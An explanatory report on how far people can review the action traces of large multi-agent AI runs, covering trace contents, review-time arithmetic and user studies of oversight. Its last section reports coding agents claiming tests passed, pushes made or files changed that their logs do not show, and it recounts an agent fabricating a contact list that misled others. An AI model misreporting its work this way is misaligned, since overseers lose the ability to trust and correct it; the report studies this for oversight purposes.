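# Whether humans can meaningfully review the action traces of long multi-agent AI runs

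## What a trace contains and how long it takes to read

An AI agent is a large language model connected to software that lets it act on a computer. The model writes a next step, the software carries it out and returns the result to the model, and this repeats until the task is complete or something stops it. Each action, such as running a command, editing a file or sending a network request, counts together with its result as one tool call. Many agents can also start other agents to help them. A person can therefore type one sentence, go home, and find a one-paragraph reply in the morning, after thousands of tool calls that nobody watched.

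The software usually logs every action the agents take, so in principle a person can review them later. Whether anyone can do so in practice depends first on what the log contains and how long it is.

### How a run is built

Suppose a company asks an agent to move its customer database to a new server. This main agent starts one subagent to prepare the server, another to copy the data and a third to test the result. Each subagent can start subagents of its own. When a subagent finishes, it sends a closing message, called a self-report, to the agent that started it. Reports pass upward this way until the main agent replies to the company. A run is everything the agents do between the request and the final result.

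Each agent produces a transcript of its messages, its tool calls and, where the software keeps it, its reasoning. The trace of a run consists of all these transcripts and the links that show which agent started which.

Very little text passes between the levels. According to developer documentation from Anthropic, the company behind the coding agent Claude Code, a subagent ordinarily starts with only some standing instructions, a few facts about the project, and the prompt its parent wrote for it. It doesn't get the conversation that led up to it, unless it is a "fork", which copies the whole conversation so far. The parent then receives the subagent's final message but none of the tool calls behind it, and may condense that message in its own answer. This keeps a subagent that opens dozens of files from filling up the limited amount of text its parent can work on at once. But it also means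 that the main agent's transcript, which is the one a person is likely to have on screen, contains almost nothing of what happened two or three levels down.

Products set very different limits on how large a tree of agents can grow. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, subagents in Claude Code can by default nest three layers below the main conversation. At most 20 can run at the same time, but there is no limit on how many an agent can start over a whole session. OpenAI's *Subagents* gives much tighter defaults for the coding agent Codex: one layer and six agent threads open at once. In OpenClaw, an open-source agent framework, each agent can by default have five active children at a time. For jobs that need dozens to hundreds of agents, Anthropic has a separate workflow tool, in which a script divides up the work instead of the main agent doing so in its conversation.

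*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, August 2026), a framework funded by the Australian government, drew on talks with insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups. It found that as of mid-2026 companies rarely built systems of deliberately connected agents. Coding was the exception, since commercial coding tools already start worker agents to handle parts of a task in parallel. Very large runs are therefore probably mostly software work for now.

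### What an entry shows

An entry in the trace of the database move might look like this (the example is invented):

```
time       14:22:07
agent      a-093
parent     a-018
tool       shell
arguments  rm -rf /srv/archive/2019-2024
result     exit code 0 (no output)
duration   0.8 s
```

The command deletes a folder and everything in it without asking for confirmation. An exit code of 0 means it ran without an error. A reviewer can tell from these seven lines what agent a-093 did, when, to which files and with what result, and that agent a-018 had started it.

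The entry doesn't show the reviewer why a-093 deleted the archives. They may have been duplicates, a-018 may have asked for space because the disk was full, or the person at the top may have asked for the deletion. The entry also doesn't show whether anyone had given a-093 permission to delete company records or had only left it able to. An investigator would want to know both the reason and whether a-093 had permission before almost anything else.

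Research on logging suggests that such gaps are common. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies and compares published logging methods on ten points. Most methods record each operation's inputs and results, its timing or cost, and some context. Far fewer record the agent's reasoning or the permissions under which it acted, because a logger can capture commands and outputs by monitoring the run, but someone has to set up the system to record reasoning and permissions and keep them attached to the right action. If the original log omits them, anyone analysing it later can only guess at them. Links between agents are also recorded incompletely, because logging what happened on each side of a handoff does not by itself show that the two records describe the same handoff.

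The survey left out industrial documentation, so it does not show how often commercial products have the same gaps. Some do reasonably well at recording the links between agents. In Claude Code, every message from inside a subagent includes the identifier of the tool call that started that subagent. When one agent starts another in OpenClaw, the session record includes the new agent's role and the scope of its control.

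What a trace contains also depends on where the logger sits. Most of the methods that Wang and colleagues compared run inside the agent's own software, where they have the context for an action but record only what passes through that software. If an agent runs a script that changes forty files, the log will include the script's name and printed output but may not list the files. Other methods record from outside, at a network gateway or in the operating system. They capture those effects but often cannot show which agent caused them or what it was working on. Only a few methods combine the two approaches.

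Logged reasoning would help reviewers understand why an agent acted, but only to a limited extent. Reid and colleagues treat it as well established that the reasoning a model writes out can differ from the strategy it acts on. They still count that text among the best available means of understanding an agent's choices, because the model uses it as a scratch-pad while working out an answer. A reviewer who finds "these are duplicates, safe to remove" just before a deletion has a possible explanation for it, but should check whether the deleted items were duplicates.

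Reviewers can only read a trace that still exists. Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file and, according to Anthropic, deletes it after 30 days unless the user changes the setting. A company that discovers at the end of the quarter that transcripts are missing may be too late to recover them.

### What the reviewer is after

People open a trace for different reasons, and a trace that serves one reason well can be nearly useless for another.

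A reviewer looking for errors has no particular place to start, because any call by any agent may contain one. The parts they leave unread may also contain errors, so how much of the trace they read matters most.

After a harm such as the loss of archives, a reviewer has to work backwards to find the step that caused it. Reid and colleagues list three ways this can fail. The record may be incomplete, the decisive step may be hard to pick out of a complete record, or there may be no decisive step because the harm grew out of many actions that were each reasonable on their own, which they call diffuse causation. They treat the first two as problems that better record-keeping can fix. That seems right for incomplete records but optimistic for hard-to-spot steps, because if the decisive step is one entry among thousands, a more thorough log adds more entries to search.

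It is even harder to show that the agents kept to the rules. A statement such as "no agent opened the payroll files" covers every call in the run, so a single exception makes it false. Verifying it requires a complete record, which often has to include permissions, and logging methods tend to leave those out. A good result is not evidence either way, because agents can complete a task perfectly and still break a rule.

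For any of these purposes, a review is meaningful if reviewers have a realistic chance of finding a consequential wrong action and holding someone accountable for it. They don't need to catch every clumsy file search. But a review isn't meaningful just because someone with unlimited time could have read the whole trace.

A company cannot usefully dismiss or sue an agent, which may have existed for four minutes, so the trail has to lead to a person or organisation that can answer for what the agent did. Reid and colleagues describe how the trail can break at the last step: several agents act through one shared account, one agent serves several people and nobody logs whose task it was on, or an agent has an identifier but no named owner. They add that the technology to close these gaps already exists. Where a company has not put it in place, a reviewer can find the exact command that did the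 damage and still be unable to tell who is responsible for it.

### How fast the pile grows

Let every agent make c tool calls, let every agent above the lowest level start b subagents, and let there be d levels below the main agent. Level one then has b agents, level two has b², and so on down to b^d. The total number of calls is

c(1 + b + b² + … + b^d) = c(b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1).

To get the short form on the right, call the sum in brackets S. Multiplying S by b and then subtracting S cancels every term except b^(d+1) and 1, so (b − 1)S = b^(d+1) − 1. (If each agent starts only one subagent, b − 1 is zero and the short form breaks down. The total is then simply c(d + 1).)

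Suppose each agent makes 40 tool calls (c = 40) and each agent above the bottom level starts five subagents (b = 5), down to a depth of three (d = 3). The depth is Claude Code's default limit, the five subagents match OpenClaw's default cap, and the 40 calls are an assumption. One main agent would then have 5 agents below it, then 25, then 125, for a total of 156 agents and 6,240 tool calls. Claude Code's default limits allow a tree of this size, but it would have to run in batches because only 20 subagents can run at a time.

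A reviewer who spends 30 seconds on each call needs 52 hours, or six and a half working days without a break. Thirty seconds is enough time to see that a command deleted a folder, but hardly enough to find out why.

Reading everything takes far longer. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, well below the often-quoted 300. If a call with its arguments and result averages 750 words (again an assumption, since some results are a single line and others a whole file), the trace holds 4.68 million words, which would take about 328 hours, or 41 working days, to read at 238 words a minute. In the 30 seconds mentioned above, an average reader gets through 119 words, less than a sixth of a 750-word call.

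| Levels below the main agent | Agents | Tool calls | Hours at 30 seconds a call | Hours to read in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 40 | 0.3 | 2 |
| 1 | 6 | 240 | 2 | 13 |
| 2 | 31 | 1,240 | 10 | 65 |
| 3 | 156 | 6,240 | 52 | 328 |
| 4 | 781 | 31,240 | 260 | 1,641 |

The 328-hour figure is a rough estimate. Most adults read between 175 and 300 words a minute, so the reading could take anywhere from 260 to 446 hours. Those rates also come from studies of ordinary prose, whereas a trace is full of long file paths and identifiers. Brysbaert found that longer words slow readers down, so 238 words a minute may well be too fast for a trace. On the other hand, much machine output is repetitive, and a practised reader can skip some of it. Someone only scanning for particular words might manage 650 words a minute, according to an older estimate that Brysbaert reports, and would still need 120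 hours. At 1,000 words a minute, the rate above which speed-reading researchers expect a severe loss of understanding, it would take 78 hours.

Reading time is proportional to the number of words per call. The shape of the tree has a larger effect. Increasing the number of subagents per agent from five to six raises the total from 6,240 calls to 10,360, and adding another level multiplies it by five. Real runs are less regular than the formula, with some agents starting no helpers and others a dozen. They can also be much larger than 156 agents. After AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, investigators had to deal with about 1,300 transcripts.

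A run at Codex's default depth, with a main agent and five subagents making 40 calls each, comes to 240 calls, and a person could read the trace in a morning. Review becomes difficult when subagents start subagents of their own.

Most of the work also happens at the level furthest from the person. In the example, the 125 agents on the lowest level make 5,000 of the 6,240 calls, or about 80 percent. (In a deep tree this share approaches (b − 1)/b, so it rises with the number of helpers per agent.) The main agent's own transcript holds 40 calls, or 0.6 percent of the total, so a manager who reads all of it still sees almost none of what the agents did.

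### Why nesting is more than volume

Suppose someone has plenty of time and finds the deletion. Agent a-093 ran the command because a-018 had told it to free 200 gigabytes on the archive disk and said that anything from before this year could be deleted. a-004, which was preparing the server, had told a-018 to make room for the new database. The main agent had given a-004 its job in a single line. The person who started the run had told the main agent to move the database and keep the old archives until the finance department signed off.

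The condition about finance appears only in the main agent's transcript, and the deletion appears only in a-093's. The two agents in between did nothing absurd; a-018 dealt with a full disk, and a-004 passed on an ordinary chore. A reviewer who reads only a-093's transcript sees an agent carrying out its instructions correctly, and one who reads only the main agent's sees a slightly terse handoff of a kind that is usually harmless. Neither transcript contains the decision to destroy records the company wanted to keep, because that decision resulted from steps spread across four transcripts.

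Reid and colleagues call this oversight illegibility. Planning and discussion are spread over many agents' contexts, so "no single log captures the full reasoning chain in one place", and a reviewer has to piece the whole together even when each entry is readable. They distinguish this from oversight saturation, where people cannot keep up with the amount of activity. Hiring more reviewers relieves saturation but may well make illegibility worse. Ten people could split the example trace at about 33 hours each, but each would then have only about 16 of the 156 transcripts, and whoever got a-093 would probably not have the main agent's as well. Reid and colleagues base all this on how such systems are built. Their argument is convincing, but they do not give the size of the effect.

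A trace is much quicker to review when somebody already knows which call did the harm. The reviewer can follow the links to parent agents up the tree and read only the four transcripts on that path, one per level, instead of the 156 they would have to search for an unknown error. Those four transcripts contain 160 calls, which take 80 minutes to review at 30 seconds each, or a little over eight hours to read in full. A trace can therefore be useful for explaining a known accident even when it is far too long to search for an undiscovered one.

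But this works only if the influence travelled along the links. Agents also affect one another through shared files, which the parent field doesn't capture. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when one, OpenAI's o3, made up a contact list of 93 people. A Claude Sonnet agent, asked to look up the list, created an empty file with a matching name. Every agent that later came across the file treated it as proof that the list was real. The four spent four days looking for the list, although people kept telling them that it did not exist. These agents were peers, but subagents with a common folder could go wrong in the same way. A reviewer who followed the links from any of those subagents to its parent would miss the empty file that had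 misled them.

Software can combine the transcripts into one document, but any way of ordering the entries has a drawback. Sorting by agent keeps each thread intact but hides what the other agents were doing at the same time. Sorting by time shows this, but with up to 20 agents running at once, neighbouring lines are mostly unrelated. Reid and colleagues suggest diagrams of how information moves between agents, and handoffs in a fixed format that states the objective, the sender, the receiver and the relevant context. A handoff form with a line for conditions from the original request might have saved the archives, and would at least have shown the reviewer where the condition was dropped.

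Another proposal is to test the reviewers. An organisation would give people finished runs and ask them to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence, and where somebody could have stepped in. It would then measure their accuracy, the time they took, the number of handoffs they missed and how confident they felt.

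## What people catch and miss when they read traces themselves

The experiments closest to such a test use runs short enough to review in a few minutes. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three, each with twelve employees of a large technology company who had some experience with agents. All three used Magentic-UI, an agent that does tasks in a web browser while a person watches or does something else. Its display is much easier to follow than a raw log. It lists the planned steps, briefly describes each action, summarises each group of actions and links the text to screenshots.

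### Small errors in a readable trace

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once, as they might at work, and could step in whenever they liked. In completed attempts, the person and agent together got a pizza order wrong one time in nine and a list of tuna appetisers wrong five times in ten. They miscalculated what a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium ten times in twelve.

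These results mix failures to notice an error with failures to repair it. The aquarium task partly separates the two. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated one. Three participants noticed, but none reached the right answer.

Closer reading would not always have helped. When one participant added garlic puffs and fries to the pizza order, the trace listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read that line and believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. In most of the failed recipe searches, the agent reached a page that showed the heading of the appetiser section but didn't scroll down to read the section. A trace has no entry for something the agent didn't do, so the reader has to know what should be there.

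Some participants had doubts but did not pursue them. One saw that the agent was not on the aquarium's official website and said this rather defeated the point, but trusted the answer anyway.

### A better display

Nine of the twelve participants in the first study found the text, screenshots or plans too long or repetitive. The researchers therefore prepared three shorter displays by hand for the second study and asked twelve people, eight of them from the first study, to judge answers from finished runs. The full trace stayed available beside each display.

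The first display was a flowchart of the agent's main actions. The second, called Citation, explained the answer in prose and linked parts of the text to screenshots. The third, called Specification, listed the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick for each one the agent had met, and then the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family wanted no guest passes. This display mostly did not follow the order of events.

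When the agent's answer was wrong, participants judged it correctly 39 percent of the time with the flowchart, 52 percent with Citation and 65 percent with Specification. They did far better when the answer was right (92, 83 and 100 percent). Each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may explain some of the difference between displays. Participants took almost nine minutes per answer with Specification, compared with six and a half with the other two.

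Six participants defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence of a correct answer, because an agent can visit sensible websites in a sensible order and still misread a price on one of them. A flowchart shows the order of the visits but not the misread price.

The third study tested a redesign that combined the Specification checklist with the full trace. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent had not found enough information, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or assumption took the reader to the highlighted passage or screenshot behind it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the standard display and four with the redesign. Half the answers were wrong. A timer turned red after five minutes, but participants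 could finish what they were doing.

They judged 73 percent of answers correctly with the standard display and 77 percent with the redesign. With 48 judgements per display, that is a difference of two answers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also give average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 7, for each combination of right or wrong answer and right or wrong judgement. Those averages fit only one set of counts, which makes it possible to see where the two answers came from:

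| What the participant did | Standard display: number | Standard display: confidence | Redesign: number | Redesign: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted a right answer | 22 | 5.05 | 24 | 4.71 |
| Rejected a right answer | 2 | 1.50 | 0 | – |
| Rejected a wrong answer | 13 | 3.54 | 13 | 4.23 |
| Accepted a wrong answer | 11 | 3.64 | 11 | 4.82 |

Participants missed 11 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, so the redesign's small gain came from two fewer false alarms.

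Confidence changed more. With the standard display, participants who accepted an answer were noticeably surer on average when it was right (5.05) than when it was wrong (3.64). With the redesign, the averages were 4.71 and 4.82, so their confidence no longer indicated whether the answer was right.

These are small numbers. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues measure each difference with Hedges' *g*, which divides the gap between two averages by the typical spread of individual results and corrects for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. For confidence in wrongly accepted answers, *g* was 0.85, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.01 to 1.88, which barely excludes zero. The gain in speed is less certain. Participants who caught an error took 230 seconds on average instead of 271 (*g* = −0.65), but the interval runs from −1.54 to 0.12, which includes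 zero. The interval for accuracy is also wide, so a larger study might still find a modest improvement.

Confidence could rise without accuracy for two reasons. First, the researchers based the checklist on the agent's own account, so readers saw a green tick even when the trace wrongly reported a requirement as met. The researchers suspect that the ticks made people more confident. Second, participants tended to check whatever was easy to settle. Nine of the twelve verified calculations, and several compared screenshots with the text. A successful check of this kind is reassuring but gives little evidence about whether there is an error elsewhere in the run. One participant said they could check individual facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete.

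Many participants also opened a browser and did the task themselves. The researchers think this may have made the results for the two displays more similar. A reviewer could not redo a run that took 156 agents all night.

### Knowing what to look for

People also miss errors in very short pieces of work, so length can't explain everything. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people with at least basic Python skills six small programming tasks each. A coding agent wrote one function per task. Two of the six functions were correct, two failed the automatic checks, and two had a "silent defect", an error the checks did not catch. The instructions said the checks covered only basic functionality.

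The participants were inspecting code rather than a trace, and they could run it, which a reader of an old trace usually can't do. They still resolved only 28 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed (79 percent), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Dissanayake and colleagues coded what each participant did, which shows where the checking broke down:

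| Stage reached | Cases out of 71 | Share of the previous stage |
|---|---|---|
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 | 56% |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 | 88% |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 86% |
| Fixed it | 26 | 87% |

(Participants fixed the two remaining defects without going through these stages.)

By far the largest loss comes at the start. In 65 of the 71 cases the participant did something beyond the compulsory checks, but in 23 cases they only reran the supplied example, asked the agent to check its own code, or did something similarly general.

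One task was to add up a customer's charges, and the agent's code ignored refunds. Rerunning the example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose the error. To find it, a participant had to read the code closely, or think of entering a charge and an equal refund and then realise that the balance should have been zero. Five participants produced evidence like this for one task or another but failed to see what it meant.

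Someone reading a finished trace doesn't need to fix anything, so the relevant figure is probably the 30 defects that participants recognised. But the first stage looks harder in a trace than in a single function. In the invented database move, a reviewer would notice that the deletion is wrong only if they already had the finance department's condition in mind, and that condition is in another agent's transcript.

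Programming skill helped. Beginners resolved 17 percent of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced ones 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often hand work to AI agents were not detectably better at checking it.

An organisation might respond by adding reviewers. If *k* reviewers work independently and each has a chance *p* of finding a given defect, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. At the study's average of 39 percent, five reviewers would find 92 percent of defects. But detection rates ranged from 75 percent for the refund error to 8 percent for the hardest task, with about a dozen attempts at each. At 8 percent, five reviewers would have only a 34 percent chance. Extra reviewers therefore help least with the defects that almost everyone overlooks, and in practice they would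 share many blind spots.

Warnings may help for a while. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks. They resolved 28 percent of silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second, and some said they had begun to suspect traps. Dissanayake and colleagues acknowledge that practice could account for part of the gain. They also found that people resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from just six people, so the result is only suggestive. If it holds up, a warning may wear off before trace reviewers reach the next error, because they may have to read hundreds of unremarkable calls in between.

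Reviewers' stated confidence is a poor indicator of whether they have caught a defect. Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were somewhat better, but only when compared with each person's usual ratings. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness almost one point higher, out of five, on the one they caught. Time spent was a stronger indicator. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the defects they resolved and 5.8 on those they missed, although some of the extra time must have gone into repairing them.

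### How people review at work

Participants in laboratory studies at least know that someone is watching them review. In *I'm Not Reading All of That*, Catalan, Monderin and colleagues (2026) observed four professional engineers at a software company in the Philippines as each used the coding agent Cline to write a script that reorganised Excel files. The engineers were attentive at first. Three looked through the files before starting, and three read the agent's plan closely. But once the agent began to run, it produced text faster than they cared to read. Two looked around the room, and a third made the remark that became the paper's title.

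By the end, the four participants were mostly checking whether the Excel file looked right. Catalan and colleagues then surveyed them without letting them look back at the code. None of the four could say how many functions the script contained, and only two understood what the first one did. The question about the number of functions is a harsh test, since engineers don't normally need to remember that. A study of four people and one task also can't establish how common any of this is. Still, participants in this study paid the most attention before the agent acted and the least once there was a record of actions to read.

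Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from Microsoft, where the researchers also worked. Thirteen had programmed for at least seven years, and 12 used agents every day. They oversaw agents in at least four ways: they set limits beforehand, planned the work with the agent, watched it run, and reviewed the result. Some of the earlier steps were meant to reduce the need for review afterward.

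When the developers did review, they aimed for efficiency rather than perfection. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) describes the practice reported in these interviews as spot checks and heuristic judgement instead of full review. One rule of thumb was to treat passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. This saves much reading, but it would have let through every silent defect in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues.

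Some of this comes from choices about where to spend effort, not just laziness. Before their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, who described checking important work more closely and accepting less important work with little scrutiny. One said they knew when they were doing this and saw it as a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed only after something went wrong. Matching effort to the stakes is sensible when the stakes are visible, but a file deletion in a minor subtask three levels down doesn't look important until someone needs the files.

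Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, compared ways of supervising agents that operate a computer on a user's behalf. According to Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, the strategy affected how much users were exposed to problematic actions more than how well they could correct them. If this holds more widely, the choice of strategy matters mainly before or during a run. Someone who opens the trace the next day can no longer prevent the exposure and can only try to correct the problematic actions, which the choice of strategy affected less.

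### When output doubles

Individual habits also depend on how much there is to review. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within twelve months, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

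The company reached its target in the tenth month. By then AI had written about 90 percent of pull requests, by the company's own labelling. The number of pull requests had grown 3.1-fold since early 2025 and the number of reviewers 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to check. The typical pull request had also grown, from 35 changed lines to 61.

The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share reviewed automatically by AI rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent, while the share approved without comment stayed near half. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Extra work barely changed that number and mostly led to more approvals without comment.

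The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests roughly tripled. If the 89 percent comes from the same early-2025 baseline as the growth in volume, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 against 0.11 × 1).

A reviewer who approves without comment may still have read carefully. In the programming experiment, people who resolved a defect spent 62 percent of their time without typing, compared with 43 percent for those who missed one, so a lack of visible activity doesn't prove a lack of thought. But the company's records show the same name and approval whether the reviewer read every line and had nothing to add or just clicked a button, so anyone trying to establish responsibility later can't tell which happened.

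The thinner review did not obviously harm the product. The share of changes that engineers later had to reverse stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to open a bug fix after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss many defects, incidents and maintenance problems. Perhaps the AI reviewers caught what people no longer looked for, or comments had never prevented many serious defects. A pull request also shows only changes to the code, so it would not show that an agent had deleted a folder from an archive disk.

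The evidence from open-source projects is less clear. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers between 54,000 and 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter in public repositories for AI research and development. Pull requests with signs of AI use were typically about 8 percentage points less likely to have a formal review by another person. That gap disappears when the analysis weights results by contributor, which suggests that it came more from who was contributing than from the use of AI. But among contributors classed as "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about half in early 2024 to below 30 percent.

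### Experts with more time

The participants in the experiments above were technology workers or young programmers, not professional auditors. They had minutes rather than days, and faced no consequences for being wrong. One person in the programming study said the tasks felt low-stakes and so did not deserve much effort. However, Dhanorkar and colleagues cite field research by Huang and colleagues suggesting that experienced developers rarely accept an agent's code wholesale and prefer to steer and edit it as they go. In the programming study, advanced programmers found more than three times the share of defects that beginners did.

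*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) is a better guide to what trained readers can do, because its annotators read long multi-agent traces, though from systems considerably weaker than current ones. Six expert annotators worked on runs from seven open-source frameworks, with traces averaging more than 15,000 lines. The researchers closely analyzed 150 traces and identified 14 kinds of failure, in groups such as faults in the system's design and problems between agents. They also released a dataset of more than 1,600 annotated traces.

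To find out whether different people would apply the list in the same way, three annotators labelled 15 traces independently. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.88. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of labels on which annotators agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance alone produced agreement half the time, a kappa of 0.88 would require agreement on 94 percent of labels. That is high for such long and messy material. It shows that experts with a shared set of definitions can read a multi-agent trace and reach the same diagnosis.

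They were looking for why a system had not achieved its goal, which is easier than searching a successful-looking run for an action that should not have been taken. They also had a list of failure types to look for, while most participants in the programming study had to come up with their own. Reading 15 traces of 15,000 lines each means 225,000 lines for each of three people, so a company could hardly do this for every run.

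Agreement between annotators also doesn't measure recall, the share of real problems they find, because three annotators can all overlook the same problem and still agree. Measuring recall would require planting known errors in traces of this length and counting how many the annotators find.

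## What an agent's own report leaves out

A developer who returns to a finished run seldom starts with the trace. The agent's self-report is already on the screen, and it may be all they read. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich measured how much of an agent's work such a report covers, using SWE-chat, a public collection of 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with coding agents on their own projects. The agents made 355,942 tool calls in these sessions, 83 percent of which ran in Claude Code.

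### Comparing plan, log and report

A session can leave three records: a plan the agent states before acting, the log, and the self-report. The agent writes the plan and the report but not the log, so a reviewer can use the log to check both.

To compare prose with tool calls, the researchers sorted the contents of all three records into six types of action: reading, writing, executing commands, fetching from the network, organising work (task lists and subagents), and everything else. A language model split the plans into steps and the reports into separate claims. Simple rules matched a claim to a call if the claim named a file or command. The rules could not place more than half of the claims, so a language model handled those.

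A tiny version of the database move shows how the measures work. In this invented log, one agent does the whole job in ten calls:

| Call | Type | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read | Opened the database settings |
| 2 | Read | Listed the tables |
| 3 | Execute | Checked the free disk space |
| 4 | Execute | Deleted the folder of old archives |
| 5 | Write | Wrote a script to copy the data |
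| 6 | Execute | Ran the script, which failed |
| 7 | Read | Opened the error log |
| 8 | Write | Corrected the script |
| 9 | Execute | Ran the script again |
| 10 | Execute | Counted the rows in the new database |

The agent had planned to read the settings, download a backup, write the script, run it and count the rows. It reported, "I downloaded a backup, wrote the copying script and ran it. The new database has all 48,112 rows."

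The omission rate is the share of calls that no claim refers to:

omission = 1 − (calls matched by at least one claim) / (all calls).

Each claim can match at most one call. The claim about writing the script matches call 5, the claim about running it matches call 6, and the row count matches call 10. No call matches the claim about the backup. Three of the ten calls are matched, so the omission rate is 1 − 3/10 = 0.7.

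Recoverability measures how well someone could rebuild the log from the report alone. In the study, a language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, with instructions not to add actions that merely seemed plausible. From the invented report it would probably list one network fetch, one write and two executed commands. Three of those four fit the log, and they account for three of its ten calls. The F1 score combines the two shares:

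F1 = 2ab/(a + b),

where a is the share of the list that fits the log (3/4) and b is the share of the log that the list accounts for (3/10). The result is 0.43, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1.

The third measure, the repair index, shows whether a report resembles the plan more than it resembles what the agent did. It uses the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that appears in the same order in two records, with gaps allowed:

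repair = LCS(report, plan)/|report| − LCS(report, log)/|report|,

where |report| is the number of claims. The index runs from −1 to 1, and a positive value means that the report is closer to the plan. The four invented claims are a fetch, a write and two executed commands. All four appear in that order in the plan but only three do in the log, so the index is 4/4 − 3/4 = 0.25. The false claim about the backup accounts for the difference.

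### Four claims for 59 actions

The median session in SWE-chat had 59 actions, and the median report made four claims. Across 5,115 sessions, reports omitted an average of 90.6 percent of the agent's actions.

Much of the high omission rate follows from how short the reports are. Four claims can match at most four calls, which leaves at least 55 of 59 unmatched, an omission rate of at least 0.93. The measure also makes reports look less complete than they are, because a claim such as "I updated all 39 test files" counts for one call at most, although a reader would take it to cover 39.

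But the 9.4 percent is an average over sessions, so a session of ten calls counts as much as one of a thousand. The researchers extracted 20,641 claims. Even if each had matched a different call, the reports would have covered only 5.8 percent of the 355,942 calls. Coverage in very long runs is probably well below 9.4 percent.

The reconstruction test gave a mean F1 of 0.202 and a median of 0.143. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe this as recovering about a fifth of the log. Report length also limits this score. A list of four actions, all correct, would score only 0.13 against a log of 59 actions, so the typical report scored about as high as four claims could.

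Reports left out about as much when the work was good as when it wasn't. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, and the reconstruction score barely correlated with how far the agent had departed from its plan. A short report therefore gives a reviewer little reason to think a session needs a closer look.

Agents abandoned 28 percent of their planned steps on average. The researchers measured departure from the plan as 1 − LCS(plan, log)/|plan|, which is 0.2 in the invented example because four of the five planned steps appear in the log in order. Across the 2,327 sessions with all three records, the median repair index was zero, so reports did not generally lean toward the plan. But the index rose as execution departed from the plan, with a correlation of 0.55. Reports were closer to the log when agents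 kept to their plans, and closer to the plan when agents departed furthest from it.

Part of this pattern follows from the definitions. The repair index can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the whole plan appears in order in the log, any sequence that the report shares with the plan must also appear in the log. Some of the correlation could therefore arise even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. The researchers adjusted for the lengths of the records, which barely changed the result but does not remove this constraint. They also caution that the index is not evidence of intent or of false statements about outcomes. Still, a reviewer who has the plan could usefully start by checking the log for each planned step that the report presents as done.

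### Claims without support in the log

Some agents report work that doesn't appear in their logs. In one session, the agent reported "All tests pass," but in the twelve calls in the relevant log, it had read files and searched the text of the tests without running them. Another agent reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the code, when it had only checked their status. A third claimed to have created a pull request, but its log showed only that it had inspected an automated check and read some files. Others reported counts, such as 39 modified files, when their logs showed only a handful of edits.

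Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich wanted to know how common such claims were, but their method for counting them failed. They took 99 claims that the language model had judged and checked each one against the log by hand, without seeing the model's verdict:

| | Model: supported | Model: unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| By hand: supported | 29 | 7 |
| By hand: unsupported | 37 | 26 |

The model and the researchers agreed on 55 of the 99 claims, or 56 percent, when chance would have produced about 45 percent. Cohen's kappa was 0.185, compared with 0.88 for the expert annotators of multi-agent failures. Most of the model's errors favoured the agent. The model accepted 37 claims that the researchers rejected and rejected seven that they accepted.

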